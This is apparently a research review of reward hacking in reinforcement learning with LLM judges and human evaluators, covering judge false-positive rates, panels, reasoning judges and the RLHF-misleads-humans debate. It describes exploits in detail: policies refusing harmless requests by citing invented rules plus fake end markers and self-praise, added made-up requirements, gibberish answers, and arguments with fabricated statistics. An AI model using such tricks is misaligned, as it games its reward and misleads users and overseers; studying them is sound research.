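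So the errors that survive a stronger judge seem to be convincing to more judges, while those that survive a weak judge seem to exploit weaknesses specific to that judge. If we count an error as subtler when other judges miss it too, this supports the hypothesis of fewer and subtler errors. The support is limited because the lowest value for the stronger judges is barely above the highest for the weak one, some of the answers that passed the 7-billion-parameter judge were correct, and the comparison used only one outside judge.

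This result is compatible with the steady share of arithmetic slips, because the same wrong sum can stand out in a muddled solution and go unnoticed in an orderly one. The work of policies trained against the weakest judges deteriorated so badly that an outside judge may have easily rejected their errors, whatever kind they were.

### Why training finds some errors and not others

Wang's policies wrote fluent wrong solutions and did not discover any trick based on single words or symbols, like the near-empty answers that fool much larger judges. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* suggests why. Its researchers define a trick's exposure as

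answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × FPR for the trick.

A trick's exposure is the expected number of rewards it earns per step at the start of training. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.

The researchers tested 14 families of crude tricks on a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy produced these tricks on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the exposure would be below 0.03, and in the main runs the policy never came to exploit a trick with an exposure below 1.92. The researchers therefore planted the tricks in the policy's earlier training data at different rates. In each of the 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit a trick, the first trick it exploited had the highest exposure. That trick had the highest FPR in only 6 of these runs.

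Policies make fluent errors without anyone planting them. The smaller policy in Wang's experiment got about 78% of its training answers wrong at the start. With 64 answers per step, even the best judge, which had an FPR of 0.16, initially accepted about 8 wrong answers per step. A modest FPR on ordinary mistakes may therefore matter more than a strange string that a judge accepts in a static test. However, crude tricks can appear later. Once one trick dominates the policy's answers, a second trick can replace it if the policy still produces the second occasionally and the judge accepts it more often than the first.

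Exposure also helps to explain how a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version fine-tuned to verify answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had reported the same conflict between accuracy on fixed answers and resistance to hacking. These judges compared answers with a reference, so Wang's link between AUC and the plateau may hold only for general-purpose judges that work without a reference.

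Larger, newer models can still have such weaknesses. In the same tests, a Qwen3.6 judge with 35 billion parameters accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of problems. But a Qwen3.8 judge with 27 billion parameters accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 1.5% of problems.

### When a model judges its own answers

Wang used separate models as policy and judge, while Zhou used one model as both. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote several answers to each GSM8K question and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

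Subtracting accuracy from Zhou's formula for the acceptance rate gives the gap between approval and accuracy:

gap = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × FNR.

EM, short for exact match, is accuracy measured against the answer key, and FNR, the false negative rate, is 1 − TPR. With Zhou's accuracy figures and the error rates from one of the three runs, the gap was

- before training: 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51
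- after training: 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.72

After training, the average over the three runs was 0.735. Accuracy and the false negative rate hardly changed, so almost all of the increase came from the false positive rate. When Zhou repeated the training using the answer key instead of the judge, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap stayed the same, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO itself.

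#### Larger judges and other families

Zhou then tested the answers on judges that were not used in the training. The table covers the same run as the calculation above, and its last column applies Wang's fooled fraction to Zhou's figures.

| Judge | FPR before → after | Discrimination before → after | Fooled fraction h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.31 → 0.06 | 0.73 |
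| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 → 0.83 | 0.36 → 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.21 → 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.17 |
| All of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma must accept | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.20 |

The larger Qwen judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but the one with 14 billion parameters still accepted 77% of them. Llama accepted the fewest, partly because it became stricter with all answers. Its acceptance of correct answers fell from 75% to 65%, so it too could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones.

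The wrong answers that passed were neatly structured and shorter on average than before, with mistakes in the arithmetic, so the errors did not depend on strange formatting or extra length. The 4-billion-parameter judge was able to catch them, since it accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers when Zhou made it commit to its own answer first. The results show that the errors convince models that judge an answer at face value, but Zhou did not test whether people would struggle to find them.

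#### Why a panel of judges didn't help

A panel that accepts an answer only if every member does should be stricter than any one judge. Zhou's three-family panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the run shown above. If the judges' mistakes were independent, it would have accepted 47%, the product of their FPRs. Over the three runs, the panel accepted 65% on average. Of the wrong answers that newly passed all three judges after training, nearly half (117 of 255) had previously passed none of them.

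Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to plausibility. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, then so is any panel where an approval never counts against the answer, such as one that requires a majority or unanimity. Making wrong answers more plausible therefore raises the panel's FPR or leaves it unchanged. The argument fails if one judge can work out the right answer and rejects anything that differs from it.

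Using the panel as the reward did not solve the problem either. The panel's FPR rose from 41% to 73%, below the 89% that the single judge reached on the same kind of small test set. But a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge outside the panel went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. When the policy was trained against the single judge, the Qwen judge accepted 77%, though on a different set of questions. The stricter panel accepted fewer errors than the single judge, but the new errors seem to have been harder for an outside judge to catch. Wang's transfer results show a similar pattern.

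Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Their judges came from different developers, but all tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. When one judge wrongly rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three did too 76% to 88% of the time. The two models trained under a majority vote of five judges said "I don't know" for 85% and 95% of the former capitals they could previously name.

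In that experiment, however, the models memorised accepted wrong answers to the training questions but rarely carried the pattern over to new ones. In the maths experiments, by contrast, approval also rose on problems outside the training set. A convincing style of solution can be reused on other problems, unlike a false fact, which fits only one question.

#### When policy and judge grow together

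Zhou also repeated the self-play with larger models as both policy and judge. The FPR rose from 0.65 to 0.89 at 4 billion parameters, from 0.44 to 0.93 at 8 billion and from 0.60 to 0.89 at 14 billion. Size gave no lasting protection, and the 8-billion-parameter judge, which was the strictest at the start, accepted the largest share of wrong answers by the end.

The gap account would predict this result, because the judge never becomes more capable than the policy. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the judge's ability matters. But the policy and the judge also started as the same model in these runs, which may have made it easy for the policy to write what the judge rates as plausible. The test set also had only 128 questions. Wang's crossed design is better suited to separating the effect of the judge's ability from that of its lead over the policy, although its models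 are smaller.

Self-play does not always produce judge hacking. When Zhou used Gemma-3 12B as both policy and judge, approval rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. In the three hacked runs, the share of answers cut off by the length limit, a flaw most readers would notice immediately, rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. Wang's smallest judge had a similar weakness, accepting 97% of wrong answers that broke off early.

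#### The effect of suppressing reasoning

The headline result, 94% approval with 20% accuracy, comes from a policy whose accuracy Zhou deliberately kept low. The model's reasoning mode was switched off, and the instructions asked for only a final answer and a trace of the working in a fixed format. When the same 4-billion-parameter model could reason, it got 84% of a related set of problems right. Self-play still left the judge with an FPR of 0.54, but the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 percentage points because there were so few errors.

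Harder tasks can produce that situation without any suppression. Zhou had a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, with its reasoning mode on. A single program passed the hidden tests 27% of the time, and the model's approval of its own work was 20 points higher. Best-of-16 selection raised this gap to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only to 29%. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge made the selection, the gap was again smaller, at 38 points.

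However, the prompt could matter more than size. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters underrated the programs by 11 points under strict instructions and overrated them by 72 points under lenient ones.

### Larger judges and tasks without an answer key

The judges that Wang and Zhou tested have at most 14 billion parameters. *RANGER* (2026) used three Mistral judges, with 8, 24 and 128 billion parameters, to reward an agent for finding relevant paths through a network of linked facts. The agent trained with the smallest judge did worse than a baseline system. Training with the 24-billion judge improved results substantially, but the 128-billion judge added only a marginal gain. The smallest judge gave the highest rewards and the largest gave the lowest, which fits the pattern of larger judges accepting fewer poor answers. *RANGER* also used a language model to score the final results, so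 the small gain beyond 24 billion parameters could partly reflect that scorer's limits.

Liu and colleagues found that on open-ended tasks, policies trained against larger direct-verdict judges started hacking the judge later and reached a higher peak quality, but every policy was hacking severely by the end of training.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of both judge and policy in story writing. A separate 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit readers' votes compared the stories, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from its choices. With direct-verdict judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy was rated 1467 when its judge was the same size, 1513 when the judge had 8 billion parameters, and 1630 when it had 14 billion. The 163-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons.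 Increasing the judge's size therefore still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy.

When the researchers kept the judge at 4 billion parameters and doubled the policy to 8 billion, the rating rose to 1645. A more capable policy writes better stories to begin with, and this may have outweighed any increase in hacking, which a strict gap account predicts when the policy overtakes the judge.

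As in the maths experiments, a judge's accuracy on fixed answers did not determine how well it trained a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved several versions of one judge during its training. The version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

The ratings also did not reflect an obvious flaw. In the run that paired a 4-billion-parameter policy with a direct-verdict judge of the same size, 94% of the stories at the highest-rated point began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time has little chance of detecting this repetition, which a person would see at once after reading a dozen stories.

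## Reasoning judges and the tricks that still fool them

Most of the judges in the training experiments above gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Reasoning should make a judge harder to fool, and Liu and colleagues tested this on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. Training with judges that didn't reason led to the usual judge hacking. When the judges reasoned, the policies' scores rose with both the training judge and a more trusted judge. However, the best-scoring policy had found an exploit that fooled both judges but that any human reader would notice.

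### Small judges that imitate a large one

The trusted judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, set to reason at length. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to predict those scores. The direct-verdict judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned only from the scores. The reasoning judges, with at most 8 billion, first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought as well, a process called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

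1 − (judge's score − gpt-oss-120b's score)² / 81,

or −1 if they gave no valid score. This second stage mainly taught them to finish properly. Before it, 5 to 10% of their outputs were malformed, and afterwards less than 1% were.

The researchers then trained three policies (Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

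Larger direct-verdict judges only delayed the hacking. Most policies eventually received the maximum score from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, penalising the Llama policy for drifting from its starting point did not prevent the hacking at any of the four penalty strengths tested.

When policies were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, deteriorated, though less severely than those trained against a direct-verdict judge of the same size.

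### What the best-scoring policy had learned

The sudden rise came from a trick that Liu and colleagues found throughout the more than 100 answers they read from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy refused a harmless request, supposedly because the platform's rules forbade it. It then added text meant to signal that the answer had ended, followed by praise for the refusal. Last came a made-up rule that prohibited exactly what the user had asked for, and a repeated statement that refusing was correct.

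In one published example, a user asked for a short essay about personal habits, and the answer refused by citing a rule it had invented. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, treated the rule as real and reasoned consistently from it. It concluded that a refusal was the right response, wrote that it saw nothing adversarial and gave the answer 9 out of 9.

The judge's prompt already contained defences against such tricks. It marked where the answer began and ended, and included instructions to treat everything between those markers as part of the answer and to consider an answer very poor if its author had crafted it to win a high score. The researchers then varied the prompt's format, content and structure, and added rules against this trick to the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other text. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the trick, even though OpenAI had trained it with such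 attacks in mind.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists self-praise among the known exploits in training with rubrics, along with flattery and needless length.

The rise may have taken so long because the starting policy rarely produced anything like the full routine. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* found that the number of steps before a policy exploits a trick is roughly inversely proportional to the trick's exposure, the number of rewards the policy receives for it per step at the start. In its experiments, the policy received between 234 and 804 rewards for a trick before clearly beginning to exploit it. A routine with several parts would have low exposure at first, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how often early answers contained it.

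#### Transfer to GPT-4.1

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which an LLM judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On 250 creative writing requests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% after an adjustment for style. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%, and Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model than the Llama, scored 85.2%. On 500 difficult requests, mostly in subjects such as programming and maths, the Llama policy scored only 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark than the Llama policy.

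In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model against a reasoning judge that compared two answers at a time. The resulting model did answer the request, but it also added requirements the user had never stated, which its own answer met and a competing answer might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. The model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult requests, almost level with o3's 86.8%. For the difficult requests, the benchmark's prompt told GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging, but this precaution was not enough to stop the trick.

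### An obvious error that strong judges miss

The exploit that fools gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 is easy for people to spot, because anyone who asks for an essay and gets a refusal can tell immediately that the answer has failed. Stronger judges therefore don't miss only subtler errors. The refusal is a different kind of error from the fluent wrong arithmetic that Zhou's policies produced, which a hurried reader might miss.

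Liu and colleagues recognised the trick by reading the answers, but they did not test how quickly other people notice it. The invented requirements are somewhat harder to spot because they accompany a real answer, but a reader only has to check the request to see that they aren't in it.

This is strong evidence that a judge can accept an obvious failure even when it reasons at length and is much larger than the model it is judging. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because it comes from one policy model and two related tricks.

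#### Whether the small judges copied a blind spot

The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b, so they may have copied its particular blind spot. If so, a policy that learned to fool them would also fool gpt-oss-120b, and its success would be weak evidence about how easily strong judges in general are fooled.

The comparisons between judges support much of this objection. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column describes how gpt-oss-120b scored the policies trained against that judge.

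| Training judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct verdict, given rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, distilled long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14B, direct verdict | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 8B, distilled medium reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, lower than with long reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, distilled long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
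| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 8B, distilled short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium reasoning |

Agreement on fixed answers does not explain the outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement, a 14-billion-parameter model that used rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, failed in training. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge agreed less often, yet the scores of policies trained with it kept rising. Without distillation, that judge's agreement fell by less than one point, but the usual form of hacking returned. An unmodified Qwen3 4B reasoning judge brought only limited gains.

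The policies also did better with gpt-oss-120b as the copied reasoning grew longer, from an average of 43 tokens (words or parts of words) in the short version to 200 in the medium and 982 in the long.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges work better if they learn from the reasoning of the trusted judge, gpt-oss-120b, and reason for long enough. But the results would look the same if a closer copy of gpt-oss-120b just trained the policy to fool that model more effectively. We can't use gpt-oss-120b's scores to tell which explanation is right, because the trick raises those scores too.

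Copying doesn't fully explain the transfer to GPT-4.1, since the training judges had not learned from that model. However, OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share weaknesses. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge, because GPT-4.1's results are easier to reproduce. It is therefore unclear whether the trick would work on another developer's models.

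#### A later experiment with the opposite result

Raychev and colleagues also compared reasoning and direct-verdict judges in story writing. On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the trusted judge more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But training against the direct-verdict judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average advantage over all eight was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% in head-to-head comparisons. Policies trained against reasoning judges also fell further from their peak rating by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for policies trained against direct-verdict judges.

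The two studies used different kinds of trusted judges, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues' trusted judge gave direct verdicts, so it had no reasoning for the smaller judges to copy. Their reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning without distillation, like the judges in the table whose policies collapsed. In both studies, policies tended to score best when the training judge and the trusted judge reached their verdicts in the same way.

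Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences between the two direct-verdict judges might explain part of their result, though they haven't tested this. When they had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from direct-verdict training 42 times, which is no clear advantage. So neither study shows whether reasoning improves a judge as a source of reward. Ratings by people, or by judges unrelated to those used in training, would be more informative.

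### Accurate maths judges that policies still hacked

A reference answer should make a judge harder to hack. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested this in maths, using LLM judges alongside a rule-based checker. The checker almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected some correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. An LLM judge therefore rechecked every answer the checker rejected.

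This worked well at first. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 55.0% on six maths benchmarks when trained with the checker alone, and 57.3% when a general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was added as the second judge.

The researchers then fine-tuned that judge on examples of its own reasoning that had led to the right verdict. Among answers the checker had rejected, the judge recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. The best version saved during this run averaged only 55.6%.

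The same fine-tuned judge failed on two other training sets. On a second maths set, the policy averaged 55.5%, compared with 58.7% when trained with the checker alone. In general science, a policy trained with the fine-tuned judge scored 35.9% on a set of difficult questions, down from 36.4% before training. With the checker alone, it reached 41.4%.

These exploits are even more obvious to a person than an unjustified refusal. The fine-tuned judge was small, but larger judges had related weaknesses when the researchers tested 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. Qwen2.5-Math 72B accepted 12.0% of the fake answers on average, compared with 1.2% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 72B, so specialising in maths did not make the judge safer. Larger judges generally did better, but Qwen2.5 32B accepted 16.6% of the fake answers that merely claimed to be correct and provable, while the 14- and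 72-billion-parameter versions accepted none.

The low rate for Qwen2.5 72B may depend on the prompt, which gave general-purpose judges the reference answer but not the question. Zhao and colleagues found that near-empty answers fooled the same model very easily until they removed the question from the prompt.

#### A direct-verdict judge that held up

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the one judge that the policy did not learn to fool during training was xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to give its verdict directly. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o-based measure, and the policy kept improving. The researchers argue that a chain of thought gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the judge.

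By contrast, the direct-verdict judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments were easy to hack. This is probably due in large part to the difference in tasks. xVerify compares a short final answer with a reference, which may require little reasoning, while a judge of open-ended answers must work out what counts as a good response without one. The researchers also did not compare xVerify with an otherwise identical judge that reasons, so its training data may matter more than its lack of reasoning.

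#### Replication and attempts to block tricks

As described above, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* replicated the comparison between the fine-tuned judge and the model it came from. In those experiments, policies exploited tricks only on hard problems, and the way GRPO calculates its updates suggests why. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets a boost of

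√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q)).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted trick therefore competed with fewer accepted answers on hard problems and received a boost about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones. Developers also have the most reason to want a capable judge for hard problems.

Blocking a known trick gave little protection. The researchers repeated four hacked runs with a rule that rejected one trick, and the policy exploited another every time. In the two runs where the rule blocked the trick the policy had exploited first in the original run, hacking began only 10 and 20 steps later.

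### Other reasons an accurate judge can train a poor policy

A judge can also be accurate on fixed answers but give a policy too little to learn from, because GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group gets the same score. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge did well on fixed answers but gave nearly constant rewards within each group during training. A similar judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores and trained the policy that GPT-4o rated highest. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only eight groups per judge.

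Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a similar conflict on medical and scientific questions. Their judges either marked each rubric criterion true or false or scored it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, scoring from 0 to 10 made verdicts less accurate in all four settings. Yet it produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because it created fewer ties. The gains were mostly small, at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

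Zhang and colleagues also compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. Writing it afterwards produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, most consistently with a weak 3-billion-parameter judge. This may be because a mistaken critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict only if it comes first. Asking a judge to write its critique first therefore won't necessarily make it a better source of reward.

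#### When the criteria are incomplete

A policy can also exploit gaps in the rubric even when the judge applies it mostly correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. Their rubrics asked for specific medical or scientific content, so the policy had little to gain from an unjustified refusal. The policy's reward stayed close to the scores three frontier models gave using the same rubrics.

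When those three models judged medical answers with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of requests, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so training did little to discourage irrelevant or false material.

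A stronger training judge reduced this damage but did not prevent it. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. On scientific questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. A reader would easily notice the extra length, but might need expert knowledge to recognise the false claims within it.

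## Human evaluators and answers trained on approval

People would easily spot the refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b, so those refusals don't show that training on approval produces errors people miss. The evidence usually cited for that claim is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the study's models were no better at answering questions or writing programs, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. Another group later reran one of the experiments and found faults in the training set-up. Those faults weaken the study as evidence about ordinary training, but they don't change how the evaluators responded to the answers.

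### The reading and programming tasks

The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy chose one and wrote an argument for it. The programming task uses APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

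The researchers tried two reward models on QuALITY. They trained a task-specific one on 8,525 examples to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and a general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated human checking with a rule. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The policy therefore earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The verdicts correlated less strongly with whether the program was actually correct (0.49).

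Both policies had about 7 billion parameters. For each task, evaluators judged answers that were generated before and after training for 250 questions, without knowing which were which. On QuALITY, they had the full passage and three minutes. On APPS, they had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct, in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance.

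| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Human FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS. Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that cites the study, reports that it fell by 1.8 points under the general reward. Wang and Zhou also found that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat with LLM judges.

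The evaluators were poor at the reading task even before the training. The policies were right about half the time, and in that case

error rate = ½ × (1 − TPR) + ½ × FPR = ½ × (1 − discrimination).

Discrimination is therefore roughly 1 minus twice the error rate, which gives 0.14 to 0.18 before training. After training, it was about 0.04 with the general reward and −0.17 with the task-specific one. A negative value means people accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

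Each FPR is based on only about 100 wrong answers, so the increases have a margin of error of roughly 13 points. But the error rate rose for most evaluators (71% to 76% on QuALITY and 90% on APPS), so the results don't come from just a few people.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the FPR rose much less than with the original rewards. The rise in the main experiments therefore seems to come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

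### What the misleading answers looked like

The researchers calculated the FPR only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. On QuALITY, each question had one wrong option, so the policy was defending the same wrong answer both times. The whole increase must therefore come from the arguments, which made the same error harder to recognise in three minutes.

Before training, the arguments often had obvious flaws. One began as a defense of option A and ended as a defense of option B. Others contained made-up evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, the arguments were more consistent, cited passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and contained subtler errors about cause and effect. In one example, the policy supported its answer about open-access publishing with precise figures for economic gains in Britain and Australia, which Wen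 and colleagues say it made up. The evaluator agreed with the answer and mentioned the statistics as a reason.

Wrong programs from the original policy typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained policy could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained policy also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, the original policy's program tried to read the banknotes of people who might not exist, such as someone ahead of the first customer. The evaluator found this just by reading the code. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it didn't have this mistake and it passed five tests.

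These programs didn't necessarily have smaller flaws. In one pair, the program that fooled the evaluator passed 26.8% of the full test set, while the one the evaluator rejected passed 58.3%. The trained policy's wrong programs used fewer helper functions and had more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had similar trouble with hard-to-read solutions.

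Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers with a probe, a small classifier applied to the policy's internal activity. It was based on a method that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On Wen and colleagues' policies, the probe did little better than guessing. This may be because these policies did not represent their answers as wrong, whereas the sleeper agent had learned to produce flaws when triggered.

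### How careful the evaluators were

The evaluators were careful and qualified. The 35 people who judged the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 and dismissed those who did badly in training, especially those who agreed with every argument. The 10 who judged programs were students with Python experience, selected from 20. The interface blocked copying so that they couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT.

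The evaluators also didn't put less effort into judging the trained policies. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes before and after training. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Three minutes is very little time for the reading task, though. A passage of 5,000 tokens has around 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators could look up a few details but otherwise had to rely on the argument. The correct answers in the dataset come from people who had no time limit. The study therefore shows what evaluators miss when they are in a hurry. Wen and colleagues note that they did not compare evaluators of different ability, and they did not vary the time limit either.

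The evaluators' stated confidence is less informative, particularly on APPS. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9, a wrong one earned $1, and answering "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with no idea could therefore expect $5 from guessing with full confidence. The researchers deliberately discouraged unsure answers and warn against treating the confidence levels as real probabilities.

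### Problems with the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the study, but in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) they challenge it. When they reproduced the training on QuALITY, their policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, either almost always A or almost always B. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

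The code suggested a reason. Neither reward model saw the passage while scoring the policy's answers, so neither could check whether an answer was right, and both could respond only to how convincing the argument sounded. The policy saw only roughly the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average passage's length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore still learn to argue well, even though it could seldom learn to answer correctly.

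They then repeated the training with the general reward model, with three changes: they gave the policy and the reward model the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and used new prompts that had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as rising reward with falling accuracy. This conflicts with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking. The newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference too. Their definition is also narrow, because it would still be judge hacking if the reward rose while accuracy stayed at chance.

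Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would be fooled by the 28% of answers that were still wrong after the corrected training. Those answers would be particularly informative, because they were still wrong even though the reward model had the information needed to check them.

Their objections to the programming experiment are weaker. The training code truncated about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

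#### The reply from Wen and colleagues

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They add that popular training software often cuts off long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on very long texts. They also point out that they never instructed the policies to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so, so any deception was unintended.

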